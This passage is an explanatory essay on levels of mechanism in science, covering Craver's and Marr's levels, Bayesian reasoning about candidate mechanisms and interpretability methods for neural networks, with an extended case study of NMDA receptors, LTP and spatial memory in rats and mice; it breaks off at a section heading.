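# Levels of mechanism: how findings about parts, organisation and environment constrain explanations of a system's behaviour

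## Mechanisms, levels and what it takes to rule a mechanism out

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they fit together. Biologists explain vision and memory this way, engineers do the same for microchips, and a growing research field is trying to do so for trained neural networks. A behaviour usually has more than one possible mechanistic explanation, because different arrangements of parts can do the same job. Researchers therefore look for findings that narrow the choice, which may concern the parts, the wiring, or the task and surroundings in which the whole system works.

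Suppose a sealed calculator divides whole numbers. Given 12 and 4, it displays 3. It might subtract 4 from 12 repeatedly until nothing remains and count the subtractions. Or it might look up the logarithms of 12 and 4 in a table, subtract one from the other and convert the result back, since the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of two logarithms. An engineer who opened the case and found a subtraction circuit would learn something true about the calculator, but not which method it uses, because both designs contain such a circuit. Timing the calculator could help distinguish them, because counting subtractions takes far longer for 1,000 divided by 2 than for 12 divided by 4, while the logarithm method needs the same few steps each time.

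The two designs are candidate mechanisms, meaning that each could produce the behaviour given what the engineer knows so far. As long as the evidence fits more than one candidate, it underdetermines the explanation.

### Parts, components and levels

Philosophers of science have defined "mechanism" in many ways since the 1990s. In the broadly accepted minimal version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities together produce a given behaviour of a whole. A mechanism is therefore always a mechanism of something a neuron does, not of the neuron itself, and researchers have to choose which behaviour to explain. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, take the nerve impulse as an example. When a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane changes and the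 sodium concentration inside it briefly rises. Scientists can measure both, but only the voltage change belongs to the behaviour they set out to explain.

A mechanism differs from a heap because its parts are organised. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *Levels* (2015), imagines rearranging the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The mass would stay the same, because it is the sum of the cells' masses however they are arranged, but the capacity to process information would be lost.

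A part can also sit inside a system and contribute nothing to the behaviour being explained. A component is a part whose activity does contribute. Craver illustrates the difference with a pool player named Eric. The contraction of Eric's arm muscles contributes to his shot, and the shot contributes to his team's victory, so the contraction is a component in the victory. His hair goes wherever he goes but contributes to neither. A part can even correlate closely with a behaviour without contributing to it. As van Bree (2023) points out in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the pointer on a speedometer predicts a car's speed very accurately but does not help move the car.

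The usual test for a component is to disable the part and see how the whole's behaviour changes. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, accept a resulting deficit only as prima facie evidence, because the part may merely supply a background condition. Removing a calculator's battery stops it from dividing, but the battery plays no role in making 12 divided by 4 give a different answer from 12 divided by 3. Many philosophers also require that changing the whole's behaviour changes the part's activity. The absence of a deficit proves little too, because a part with a working duplicate can contribute to a behaviour that continues after the part is removed. Craver's account allows for such redundancy.

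Craver defines levels in terms of components. The activity of a part (X's φ-ing) is at a lower level than the behaviour of a whole system (S's ψ-ing) if and only if the activity is a component in that behaviour, meaning a relevant part of it in space and time.

Craver and Bechtel illustrate this with the eye, where the parts and activities at each level explain how the activity at the level above comes about. At the top level, the eye turns light into a pattern of signals in the optic nerve. One level down, a lens inverts and focuses the light and the retina converts it into neural activity. Within the retina, cells called rods and cones change their electrical state according to the wavelength and intensity of the light. Within a rod, light activates the molecule rhodopsin, rhodopsin stimulates a family of proteins, and these switch on an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger called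 cyclic GMP. With less cyclic GMP, sodium channels in the membrane close, less current flows in, and the cell's voltage shifts.

On this account, a cause and its effect are always at the same level. The change in rhodopsin causes the rod's electrical signal. But it is also one stage of the eye's conversion of light, and Craver and Bechtel hold that a stage of a process does not cause that process. Findings at one level can still be evidence about another. A fact about rhodopsin can bear on how the eye works, and a fact about the eye can bear on what rhodopsin does there.

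Levels in this sense exist only within a single mechanism. We can't say whether the hippocampus is at a higher or lower level than the kidney's filtering units, because neither is a component in anything the other does. Two components of one mechanism share a level only in the weak sense that neither is part of the other. Some philosophers think this is too little to count as a notion of levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James DiFrisco objects that the notion adds nothing to claims about what particular things consist of. He may well be right, but this does little harm, because experimenters test claims about which parts contribute to which behaviour.

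### Sizes, sciences and Marr's levels

The word "level" has several other uses in science, and Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of considerable danger in mixing them up. Size is the easiest to distinguish from levels of mechanism. No component is larger than the whole it belongs to, so levels of mechanism are always ordered by size, but size doesn't define them. In one of Craver's examples, a five-millimetre louse lives on a thirteen-metre whale. The louse is thousands of times shorter than the whale and interacts with it directly, but it is not a component in the whale's swimming.

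Scientific disciplines do not correspond to levels of mechanism either. In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers, from elementary particles up to societies, and assigned each layer its own science. Craver objects that a single science can span several layers. Neuroscientists, for example, study ions, cells, brain regions and the behaviour of whole animals, often within one theory. Two scientists can also study the same sort of object and divide it into different parts. Camillo Golgi, who stained neurons to see their shape, would have listed a cell's visible structures as its parts. Alan Hodgkin, who measured nerve impulses in the squid, would have listed membranes and electrical conductances.

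The scheme most easily confused with levels of mechanism comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who thought that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why computing that is appropriate. The algorithmic level specifies how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The implementation level specifies the physical hardware. For the calculator, the computation is division, the algorithm is either repeated subtraction or the subtraction of logarithms, and the hardware might be transistors or brass gears.

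All three descriptions cover the whole calculator, and the logarithm method is not part of division in the way a lens is part of an eye. Craver therefore treats Marr's levels as levels of realisation, in which the hardware realises the algorithm and the algorithm, in the right context, realises the computation. The context matters because subtraction amounts to division only when the inputs are logarithms.

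Shagrir and Bechtel argue that most readers of Marr have neglected the "why". Marr used a formula, $\nabla^2 G * I$, to describe what the retina does (the "what"). Here $I$ is the array of light intensities, $G$ is a bell-shaped blur and $\nabla^2$ is a second derivative, so the result crosses zero wherever brightness changes abruptly. Marr insisted that calling those places edges requires a justification (the "why"), because an edge is partly a physical thing, such as the boundary of an object. The justification has to come from facts about the visible world, and recordings from the retina alone cannot supply it.

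Marr's levels and levels of mechanism are related. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver hold that a computational or algorithmic description limits which components a system could have, and that the available components in turn limit the description. For example, a calculator without enough memory for a logarithm table cannot be using the logarithm method. Shagrir and Bechtel accept that computational descriptions constrain mechanisms, but they keep the computational level separate from the algorithmic one, because explaining the computation requires looking outside the system to the world in which it works.

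### Excluding a candidate and reweighting it

Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* gives the standard definition of a constraint, which Miłkowski quotes in *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms* (2016). A constraint is a finding that "shapes the boundaries of the space of plausible mechanisms" or changes how probability is distributed over that space. A finding can therefore show that some candidate mechanisms are impossible, given what is known about the components and their organisation, or make some more probable without ruling any out.

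Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts both into one expression. For candidate mechanisms $M_1, M_2, \dots$ and a finding $E$,

$$P(M_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}$$

The prior $P(M_i)$ is the probability of a candidate before the finding. The likelihood $P(E \mid M_i)$ is the probability of getting that finding if the candidate is the real mechanism. The posterior is the candidate's probability after the finding. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the candidates so that the posteriors add up to 1.

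Suppose the engineer adds a third design, a calculator that stores a complete table of answers and computes nothing. She gives repeated subtraction a prior of 0.5, the answer table 0.3 and the logarithm method 0.2. Then she runs a thousand divisions that should give whole numbers, and a few come out slightly wrong, such as 6.9999 instead of 7. A device that counts subtractions can only display whole counts, so the finding has probability 0 under that design. An answer table would produce these errors only if somebody had entered bad values, so she gives the finding a probability of 0.2 under that design. Rounded logarithms readily produce such errors, so she gives it 0.8 under the logarithm method.

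| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated subtraction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table of answers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Difference of logarithms | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The mechanism that was most probable at the start is now ruled out, and the logarithm method, which started as unlikely, is now the most probable. The ruled-out mechanism will stay at zero whatever the engineer finds next, because updating multiplies its current probability, and any multiple of zero is zero. The answer table, at 0.27, can still become more probable. Suppose she opens the case and finds a very large memory chip, which has a probability of 0.9 if the device stores all its answers and 0.1 if it stores only logarithms. The probability of the answer table then rises from 0.27 to 0.77, and that of the logarithm method falls from 0.73 to 0.23.

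Later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so the assumptions behind an exclusion matter. The engineer assumed that the display worked properly. If she allows one chance in a hundred that a faulty repeated subtracter would give the same errors, its posterior is about 0.02, and later evidence could raise it. Most exclusions in empirical science are likewise strong only as long as some background assumption holds. The posteriors also add up to 1 by construction, whether or not the real mechanism is on the list. If the calculator actually multiplies by stored reciprocals, a method the engineer never considered, eliminating candidates only makes her more confident in a wrong one.

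The formula also shows that a finding doesn't change the relative probability of two candidates if it is equally likely under both. The subtraction circuit is therefore no help in deciding between repeated subtraction and the logarithm method, although it would be strong evidence against a pure table of answers.

Miłkowski objects to part of Craver's definition because some of the constraints Craver himself lists, such as the principle that a mere sequence of events explains nothing, are norms of good explanation rather than empirical findings. He would rather speak of constraints on descriptions of mechanisms, which would also cover idealised models, whose frictionless motions and point masses match no physically possible mechanism. He is right that norms do some of the constraining, but it seems simplest to keep "constraint" for findings and use the norms to decide which mechanisms count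 as candidates. An idealised model can also be a candidate if it stands for the family of real mechanisms it approximates, since taken literally it would have a prior probability of zero.

### Looking down, around and up

The title of William Bechtel's paper "Looking Down, Around and Up" is his advice on where to search. *The visual Brain in Context*, a commentary on that paper, explains that looking down means studying the parts and their operations, looking around means studying how the parts relate to one another, and looking up means studying the environment. The corresponding findings are evidence from below, evidence about organisation and evidence from above.

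The commentary's own examples come from vision. Suppose that patients with damage to V2, an area of the visual cortex, fail to see the illusory outline that most people see in a Kanizsa triangle, a figure made of three notched discs. This evidence from below makes it more probable that V2 has a role in perceiving such outlines. Evidence about organisation has overturned neuroscientists' long-held assumption that the brain processes each sense separately and combines the results only in later areas. Experimenters found that activity in the visual cortex rose when they paired a flash of light with an unexpected touch on the hand at the same place, and anatomists found direct pathways between the hearing and visual areas. A strictly separate design cannot account for these findings, but several others can. Signals might come back from the later areas, cross directly between the senses, or do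 both. Some of the effects seem to occur too early for feedback from later areas to produce them, which counts against feedback as the only explanation and makes a mixture of routes the most likely one.

Evidence from above includes the environment, the task, the larger system that the whole serves, and the whole's own behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on mechanistic explanation, also counts that behaviour as a constraint on the possible mechanisms. Timing alone can suggest how a mechanism works. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people drawings of two objects and asked whether they were the same shape in different positions or mirror images. The time people took increased linearly with the angle between the objects. We would expect this if the brain rotated a mental description step by step, but would have no reason to expect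 it if the brain compared shapes by some property that ignores orientation. The result therefore makes step-by-step rotation more likely without ruling out the other explanation. Marr (1982) describes the experiment in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, and adds that the interpretation of its result is controversial.

Marr turned to higher levels of explanation after the study of single neurons disappointed him. In 1953 Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small dark disc moving to and fro, the same object that makes an intact frog turn and snap. He suggested that they were bug detectors, and for two decades researchers hoped that recording from single neurons would explain perception. Marr shared the hope and published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. He later judged that even a correct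 theory of this kind would not have enabled anyone to program a mechanical arm. Similarly, other researchers found cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but this did not enable anyone to write a program that detects hands. Marr's best-known statement of the point, in *Vision* (Marr, 1982), is that "flight cannot be understood by studying only feathers", since we also need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers.

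Research on the body's daily clock supports his view. The clock depends on genes and proteins inside the cells of a small brain region, the suprachiasmatic nucleus. Other operations synchronise those cells with one another, set them by daylight and pass the rhythm on to the organs. *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms* argues that discovering these operations requires tools suited to the level at which they occur, and that studying what happens inside the cells does not reveal them.

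The three directions are not always sharply separate. The published version of the commentary on Bechtel, *Comments on William Bechtel's "Looking down, around, and up"* (2009), argues that internal organisation and external context can be so tightly linked that they have to be considered together. Scientists also disagree about where to begin. Van Bree describes bottom-up programmes that map the brain's parts first, top-down programmes that first settle what the brain computes, and "middle-out" programmes that start from rival algorithms and test them against brain recordings. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the findings doesn't matter as long as each new likelihood takes account of the earlier ones, but findings only help to choose between candidates that predict different things.

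### Neural networks and how researchers intervene on them

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input to the next.

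Training usually starts from random weights and automatically adjusts them in many small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the piece that came next. The value of $-\log p$ is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Facts about the data and the loss are evidence from above, because the data and the loss define the task that shaped the weights.

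Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it, through two kinds of part:

- An attention head moves information between positions. For each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream.
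- An MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on each position separately and adds its output to the same stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The standard way to turn logits into probabilities is to raise $e$ to the power of each logit and divide each result by their sum. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Researchers often track the gap between two answers' logits because it determines their relative probability.

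The residual stream lies somewhere between Craver's heap and his mechanism. Contributions to it add up, as masses do, but later heads and MLPs respond non-additively to the total. A head's effect on the answer therefore depends on what other parts have written to the stream and on how later parts respond to it.

Researchers can read every weight and activation in an artificial neural network exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They still have to find out which of these parts are components of the mechanism behind a given behaviour. They call a pattern of activity a feature when they take it to stand for one property of the input, such as a word being in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

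Ablation, the counterpart of a lesion in biology, means disabling a part to see what changes. An experimenter might set an attention head's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, and measure how much the loss rises or a logit falls. The average is often the better choice because a zero can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the damage may then reflect that unusual state more than the absence of the head.

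Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. Suppose the logit for Paris is 3 higher than the logit for Rome on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and 3 lower on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but gives one head the output it had on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the logit for Paris is now 1.5 higher than the logit for Rome, the replacement has moved the gap by 4.5 of the 6 points that separate the two prompts, or 75 per cent. The head evidently carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the answer depends on. The result leaves open how the network computed that information and whether earlier parts did most of the computation.

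Ablation and patching can also give conflicting evidence about the same part. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, ablating one changes nothing, but patching in either one restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, ablating either one destroys it, but patching in only one restores nothing.

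## How rats remember places: evidence from receptors to mazes

A rat that has found a platform hidden under cloudy water will swim back to it on later trials, using objects around the room to steer. The best-known explanation extends from the swimming animal down to a single kind of receptor molecule. Its central claim is that the rat stores the location by strengthening synapses, the junctions between neurons, in the hippocampus. Philosophers built much of their account of multilevel mechanisms on this case. Craver (2005), in *Beyond reduction*, used it to argue that neuroscience advances as researchers in different fields each add constraints to one description that spans several levels, rather than by reducing psychological theories to lower-level ones.

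### From the maze down to the receptor

Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, counts roughly four levels in the explanation of spatial memory. At the top level, an animal learns and navigates. One level down, the hippocampus produces something like a map. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from single hippocampal neurons in moving rats and found that some fired only when the rat was in a particular place. Such a neuron is a place cell, and the area where it fires is its place field. The place fields of different cells overlap and together cover the animal's surroundings. By recording from 70 to 150 cells at once, researchers can predict the rat's path from their firing.

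The synapses are one level below the map. Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in one neuron's response to signals from another. Experimenters usually produce it with a burst of electrical stimulation, such as 100 pulses in one second. It resembles a process that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together.

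At the bottom level, the NMDA receptor would allow a synapse to follow Hebb's rule. The sending neuron releases glutamate, which binds to the receptor and opens a channel into the receiving neuron. Magnesium ions block this channel unless the receiving neuron is already active. Calcium therefore enters only when both neurons are active, and it starts reactions that strengthen the synapse. In the short term, these reactions probably add or sensitise AMPA receptors, a second type of glutamate receptor. Over longer periods, new proteins seem to change the synapse's shape.

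Every step in this account is plausible, but rats might still store places in some other way, and LTP might be a laboratory effect that plays no part in normal memory. The strong form of the hypothesis is that a rat cannot form a lasting memory of a place without NMDA-dependent LTP in the hippocampus, especially in region CA1.

### Blocking the receptors with a drug

In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues infused AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, into the fluid-filled cavities of rats' brains. AP5 prevents LTP in the hippocampus but has no detectable effect on ordinary transmission there. They trained the rats to find a platform in a pool. According to Oxford University Press' *Experimental Panel 16.2* (2021), the pool was 2.14 metres across and the platform 10 centimetres. After 15 training sessions they removed the platform and let each rat swim for 60 seconds. A rat that didn't know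 where the platform had been should spend about 15 seconds in each quarter of the pool. The 20 control rats spent about 35 seconds in the correct quarter, while the 10 rats on AP5 divided their time roughly equally among the four.

The treated rats could still learn to choose between two visible platforms that were painted differently, one of which was unstable and tipped them back into the water, so AP5 had not made them blind or generally unable to learn. Rats given AP5 also still remembered locations they had learned before the treatment, which suggests that the receptors matter for forming a memory but not for retrieving it.

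These results are strong evidence against any explanation in which untrained rats learn places without NMDA receptors. They are much weaker evidence about where in the brain the receptors are needed. Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa (1996), in *The Essential Role of Hippocampal CA1 NMDA Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, point out that AP5 also reaches the neighbouring neocortex, where NMDA receptors carry a substantial part of ordinary signalling. The drug might have disrupted the processing of spatial information there, in which case the rats would have failed even if place learning did not depend on hippocampal LTP.

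Taylor, Bus and colleagues (2014), in *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition*, describe a later experiment in which rats learned one water maze without AP5, then a second maze in a different laboratory with it. This time the drug had little or no effect. If it blocked the receptors as fully as before, these rats formed a memory of an entirely new place without them, so the strong hypothesis can't be true of all place learning. The first group's failure may have had more to do with learning what the task required than with learning the place.

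But the same dose, after the same amount of training, did impair rats that had to learn a new platform position in the *old* pool. *A Specific Role of Hippocampal NMDA Receptors and Arc Protein* describes an experiment in which trained rats learned a new location under an NMDA blocker but had forgotten it 24 hours later. The paper assigns hippocampal NMDA receptors a role in both rapidly encoding new environments and consolidating memories. The drug studies' results therefore conflict on learning in new surroundings, and differences in where the drug spread could explain some of the conflict.

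### Deleting a gene in one region

Tsien and colleagues used genetics to try to solve the problem of location. Mice die around birth if they lack the gene for an essential part of the NMDA receptor throughout the body. The researchers therefore placed short DNA markers on either side of the gene and bred these mice with others whose main excitatory neurons in CA1 produced Cre, an enzyme that cuts out the DNA between the markers. The offspring grew up without obvious abnormalities, but their CA1 neurons had no working NMDA receptors.

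A companion paper by McHugh, Blum and colleagues (1996), in *Impaired Hippocampal Representation of Space in CA1-Specific NMDAR1 Knockout Mice*, reports recordings from place cells in the same kind of mice as they ran along tracks. Between them, the two papers cover all the levels in Craver's scheme:

| What the experimenters measured | Deletion mice | Control mice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA1 response 45 minutes after a 100-per-second burst, as a percentage of the response before it | 100 | 157 to 178 | Tsien and colleagues |
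| Seconds in the correct quarter of the pool, out of 60 | about 15 | 21 to 27 | Tsien and colleagues |
| Passes over the platform's former position | 1.6 | 2.8 to 4.2 | Tsien and colleagues |
| Average size of a place field, in square centimetres | 560 | 424 | McHugh and colleagues |

The deletion mice did get faster at reaching the platform, with their average time falling from 50 seconds to 28 during training. But a mouse can improve without knowing where the platform is, for instance by swimming at a fixed distance from the wall, so the experimenters relied on the test with the platform removed. The mice lacked a normal memory for the platform's location even though LTP was normal in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, and CA1 could still strengthen its synapses to some extent. In CA1, a much faster burst of 250 pulses per second produced a form of LTP that does not need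 NMDA receptors.

The recordings from place cells ruled out a different idea, that CA1 neurons have place fields only because NMDA-dependent LTP creates them. About 37 per cent of the cells in the deletion mice fired in a place-specific way, against 49 per cent in the controls, and their fields stayed in the same positions for at least an hour. But the fields were broader and often had several peaks. The cells also failed to fire together. For two cells with overlapping fields, McHugh and colleagues calculated

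$$C = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

where $R_i$ and $r_i$ are the two cells' firing rates in the $i$-th 200-millisecond interval, and the barred symbols are their averages. $C$ is positive when the cells tend to speed up and slow down together. Control pairs had clearly positive values, but in the deletion mice the average was indistinguishable from zero. Neurons further along could not have used such correlations to work out the animal's position.

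*Abolition of long-term stability of new hippocampal place cell maps* reports a compatible result from a drug study. While a drug blocked the NMDA receptors, fields formed in a new environment and remained stable for a short time, but they did not stabilise over the long term. The explanation therefore had to be more modest than the original. NMDA-dependent plasticity might sharpen the map, coordinate its cells and make it last, but it does not create the map from nothing. The mouse might need all three effects to find the platform.

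### Mice that learned the maze anyway

For some years many researchers treated the 1996 deletion as close to proof. That inference depended on the deletion staying inside CA1, but it also reached the neocortex. Taylor and colleagues recount that several groups later found Cre there in the same mouse line, along with reduced levels of the receptor. The failure in the maze could therefore have come from the neocortex, a possibility the experiment was designed to exclude.

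In 2012 David Bannerman and colleagues reported on mice with a different deletion, which removed NMDA receptors from the main neurons of both CA1 and the dentate gyrus but barely affected the neocortex. The experimenters could not produce LTP at the main input to CA1 in these mice. The mice still learned the ordinary water maze as well as controls did, and when the platform was removed they spent more time than controls in the correct quarter. Mice with damage to the whole hippocampus did badly, so the task did depend on the hippocampus.

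If these measurements are right, ordinary maze learning does not require NMDA-dependent LTP in CA1. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that made the 1996 experiment famous. Taylor and colleagues go further and conclude that *hippocampal* NMDA receptors are unnecessary for forming lasting associations with places. That conclusion seems a little too broad, since the deletion did not target CA3, another region of the hippocampus. Taylor and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the basic idea is correct but the relevant LTP occurs outside the hippocampus.

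The mutant mice did have trouble with other spatial tasks. They were slow to adjust when the platform moved to the opposite side of the pool, and slow to learn which arms of a radial maze never held food. Niewoehner, Single and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired spatial working memory but spared spatial reference memory*, had removed the receptors from the dentate gyrus alone. Their mice could still learn this kind of fixed rule, but had difficulty keeping track of recent visits. This makes it more likely that the slow learning in the radial maze came from losing the receptors in CA1, though it might require losing them in both regions.

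Taylor and colleagues suspected that the mice knew where the platform was but could not stop themselves from going to the wrong place. They tested this on 11 mutant mice and 10 controls, using two identical floating beacons, one marking the platform and the other a decoy. When every trial began halfway between the beacons, both groups learned at the same rate. When trials began close to the decoy, the mutants chose it more often than the controls. With both beacons and the platform removed, the two groups searched the correct quarter equally. They argue that NMDA receptors in CA1 help the animal detect a conflict between two responses and hold one back.

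The beacon experiment is good evidence that an animal can choose wrongly without lacking the memory, but it is weaker evidence about the molecular mechanism. The mutation also shrank a cell layer in the dentate gyrus, and NMDA receptors contribute to processes other than LTP, including the long-term weakening of synapses. Any of these could have caused the deficit.

### How quickly a place field can form

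The experiments so far removed a part and looked for the consequences. Evidence from higher levels can also constrain the rule by which synapses change, because the rule must be able to produce the place fields that animals acquire. Some of these fields appear in a single pass. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded from inside CA1 neurons while mice ran on a treadmill. Sometimes a neuron underwent a large, prolonged voltage change called a plateau potential, and from the next lap onwards it fired around the location where this had happened. The experimenters could create a field at a chosen place by injecting current to trigger a plateau there.

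The synapses that grew stronger had been active up to several seconds before or after the plateau. A rule that requires near-simultaneous activity cannot connect events so far apart. Suppose the amount of strengthening falls with the time $\Delta t$ between two events as $e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau}$. Two events one second apart then produce 37 per cent of the maximum change if $\tau$ is one second, but only $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, of it if $\tau$ is 20 milliseconds. A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers less than half a centimetre in 20 milliseconds, so a rule with the shorter $\tau$ could link only inputs from almost the same spot.

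Bittner and colleagues proposed a slower rule, called behavioural timescale plasticity. A synapse's recent activity leaves a trace that lasts for seconds, the plateau acts as a signal to learn, and the synapse changes if the two overlap. The effect reaches further back in time than forward, so the new field tends to begin before the place where the plateau occurred. The fast rule might still be part of the mechanism, but only if something brought events that were seconds apart closer together in time. Hippocampal neurons sometimes repeat a route in compressed form, which could do this.

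More recent evidence favours the slow rule. Madar, Jiang, Dong and Sheffield (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity rules driving representational shifting in the hippocampus*, built model place cells with different learning rules and compared them with recordings from mice in familiar and new surroundings. The slow rule, behavioural timescale plasticity, reproduced the lap-to-lap shifts of real place fields better than a rule based on the millisecond timing of impulses. The events that trigger it seem to be rare, though more frequent in new places. They also occur in CA3, but less often and in a somewhat different form. Because the study compared models, it makes the slow rule more probable but does not exclude rules that nobody simulated.

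The two rules may well both depend on NMDA receptors, since behavioural timescale plasticity also required them in brain slices. Deleting the receptors could therefore have removed both forms of plasticity, and we cannot tell from the 1996 results which of them the animals were missing. It is still puzzling that mice without the receptors formed place fields at all. McHugh and colleagues suggest that some place-specific firing needs no synaptic change, because the signals coming into CA1 already carry information about location, though they could not rule out a form of plasticity that works without NMDA receptors.

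### Testing whether a part is a component

Craver (2002) sorts such experiments by where the researcher intervenes and where she measures. In one strategy, she activates the whole system and observes a part, as when she records from place cells while a rat explores a maze. Any correlation she finds may be due to a common cause. In another, she disables a part and observes the whole, as when she deletes a receptor and watches the animal swim, but the damage may have side effects. Craver's third strategy is to enhance a part. If performance improves, accidental damage is unlikely to be the explanation. His example is a 1999 experiment in which Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave adult mice more of a receptor subunit that is normally common in young mice. The adults had larger NMDA currents and LTP like that of young animals, and they learned faster and remembered for longer.

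Craver turned this practice into a criterion, mutual manipulability, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A part's activity is a component in a whole's behaviour if the part lies within the whole, some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the part's activity. The second and third conditions refer to ideal interventions, a concept from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. Otherwise, the experimenter could mistake a side effect of the intervention for an influence of the first thing on the second.

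*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) restates the main objection, raised by Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter in 2016, that nobody can carry out an ideal intervention on a whole to test its parts. Lowering a rat into the pool starts it navigating, but the firing of its place cells is part of that navigation. Any intervention that changes the whole must also change some of its parts directly, and the experimenter cannot separate the two changes even in principle. This is a problem for the criterion more than for the experiments, whose usefulness neither side disputes.

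In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied that researchers do not really intervene on the whole. They set up its starting conditions and measure its outcome, and a component is something that lies causally between the two:

$$\psi_{\text{in}} \rightarrow \varphi \rightarrow \psi_{\text{out}}$$

For place learning, $\psi_{\text{in}}$ could be the training, $\varphi$ the strengthening of certain synapses and $\psi_{\text{out}}$ a search in the correct quarter. On the revised account, these results together are sufficient to show that $\varphi$ is a component:

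- Preventing $\varphi$ during training changes or abolishes the later search.
- Producing $\varphi$ directly brings about the later search.
- Training that leads to the correct search is accompanied by $\varphi$.
- The activity that experimenters produce or prevent is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity they observe during training.

The last condition is needed because one label can cover very different activities. Craver and colleagues describe a touch-sensitive neuron in a worm. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the head never will. LTP raises the same worry, because a rat in a pool does not receive the 100 electrical pulses in a second used to induce it. Some evidence suggests that training and stimulation produce the same change. When rats learned to avoid a dark chamber where they had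 received a shock, parts of the hippocampus showed changes much like those of LTP, and stimulation could then produce less additional LTP than usual. Oxford University Press describes this as arguably the strongest evidence for a role of LTP in memory, though it concerns a different task. The enhanced mice do not fully meet the second condition either, because they still had to be trained before they remembered anything.

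Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new account is still too weak. Suppose a part responds to training only when an animal is calm, and affects the animal's later search only when it is stressed. A researcher who runs one experiment on calm animals and another on stressed ones could obtain every result on the list, even though training never influences search through that part. They propose keeping the background conditions fixed and blocking the alternative routes. This matters for LTP research, where experimenters often measure synapses in slices of tissue and behaviour in swimming animals.

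They also complain that nothing follows from a failed test. Craver and colleagues accept this because parts can be redundant, and redundancy also limits what we can conclude from Bannerman's mice. The results show that NMDA-dependent LTP in CA1 is not *necessary* for ordinary maze learning, but it may still contribute in normal mice, with something else having taken over in the mice without it.

Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, raises a different worry about the 2021 reply. If being a component only means lying between a cause and an effect, then there are no levels, only a chain of causes. He proposes that researchers first establish the causal relations for each part separately and then combine them, using information about where and when each activity occurs to decide which are parts of which. Neuroscientists already seem to do something close to this. Tsien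 and colleagues, for example, did not need an intervention to discover that receptors are parts of synapses.

### Whether laboratories study the same memory

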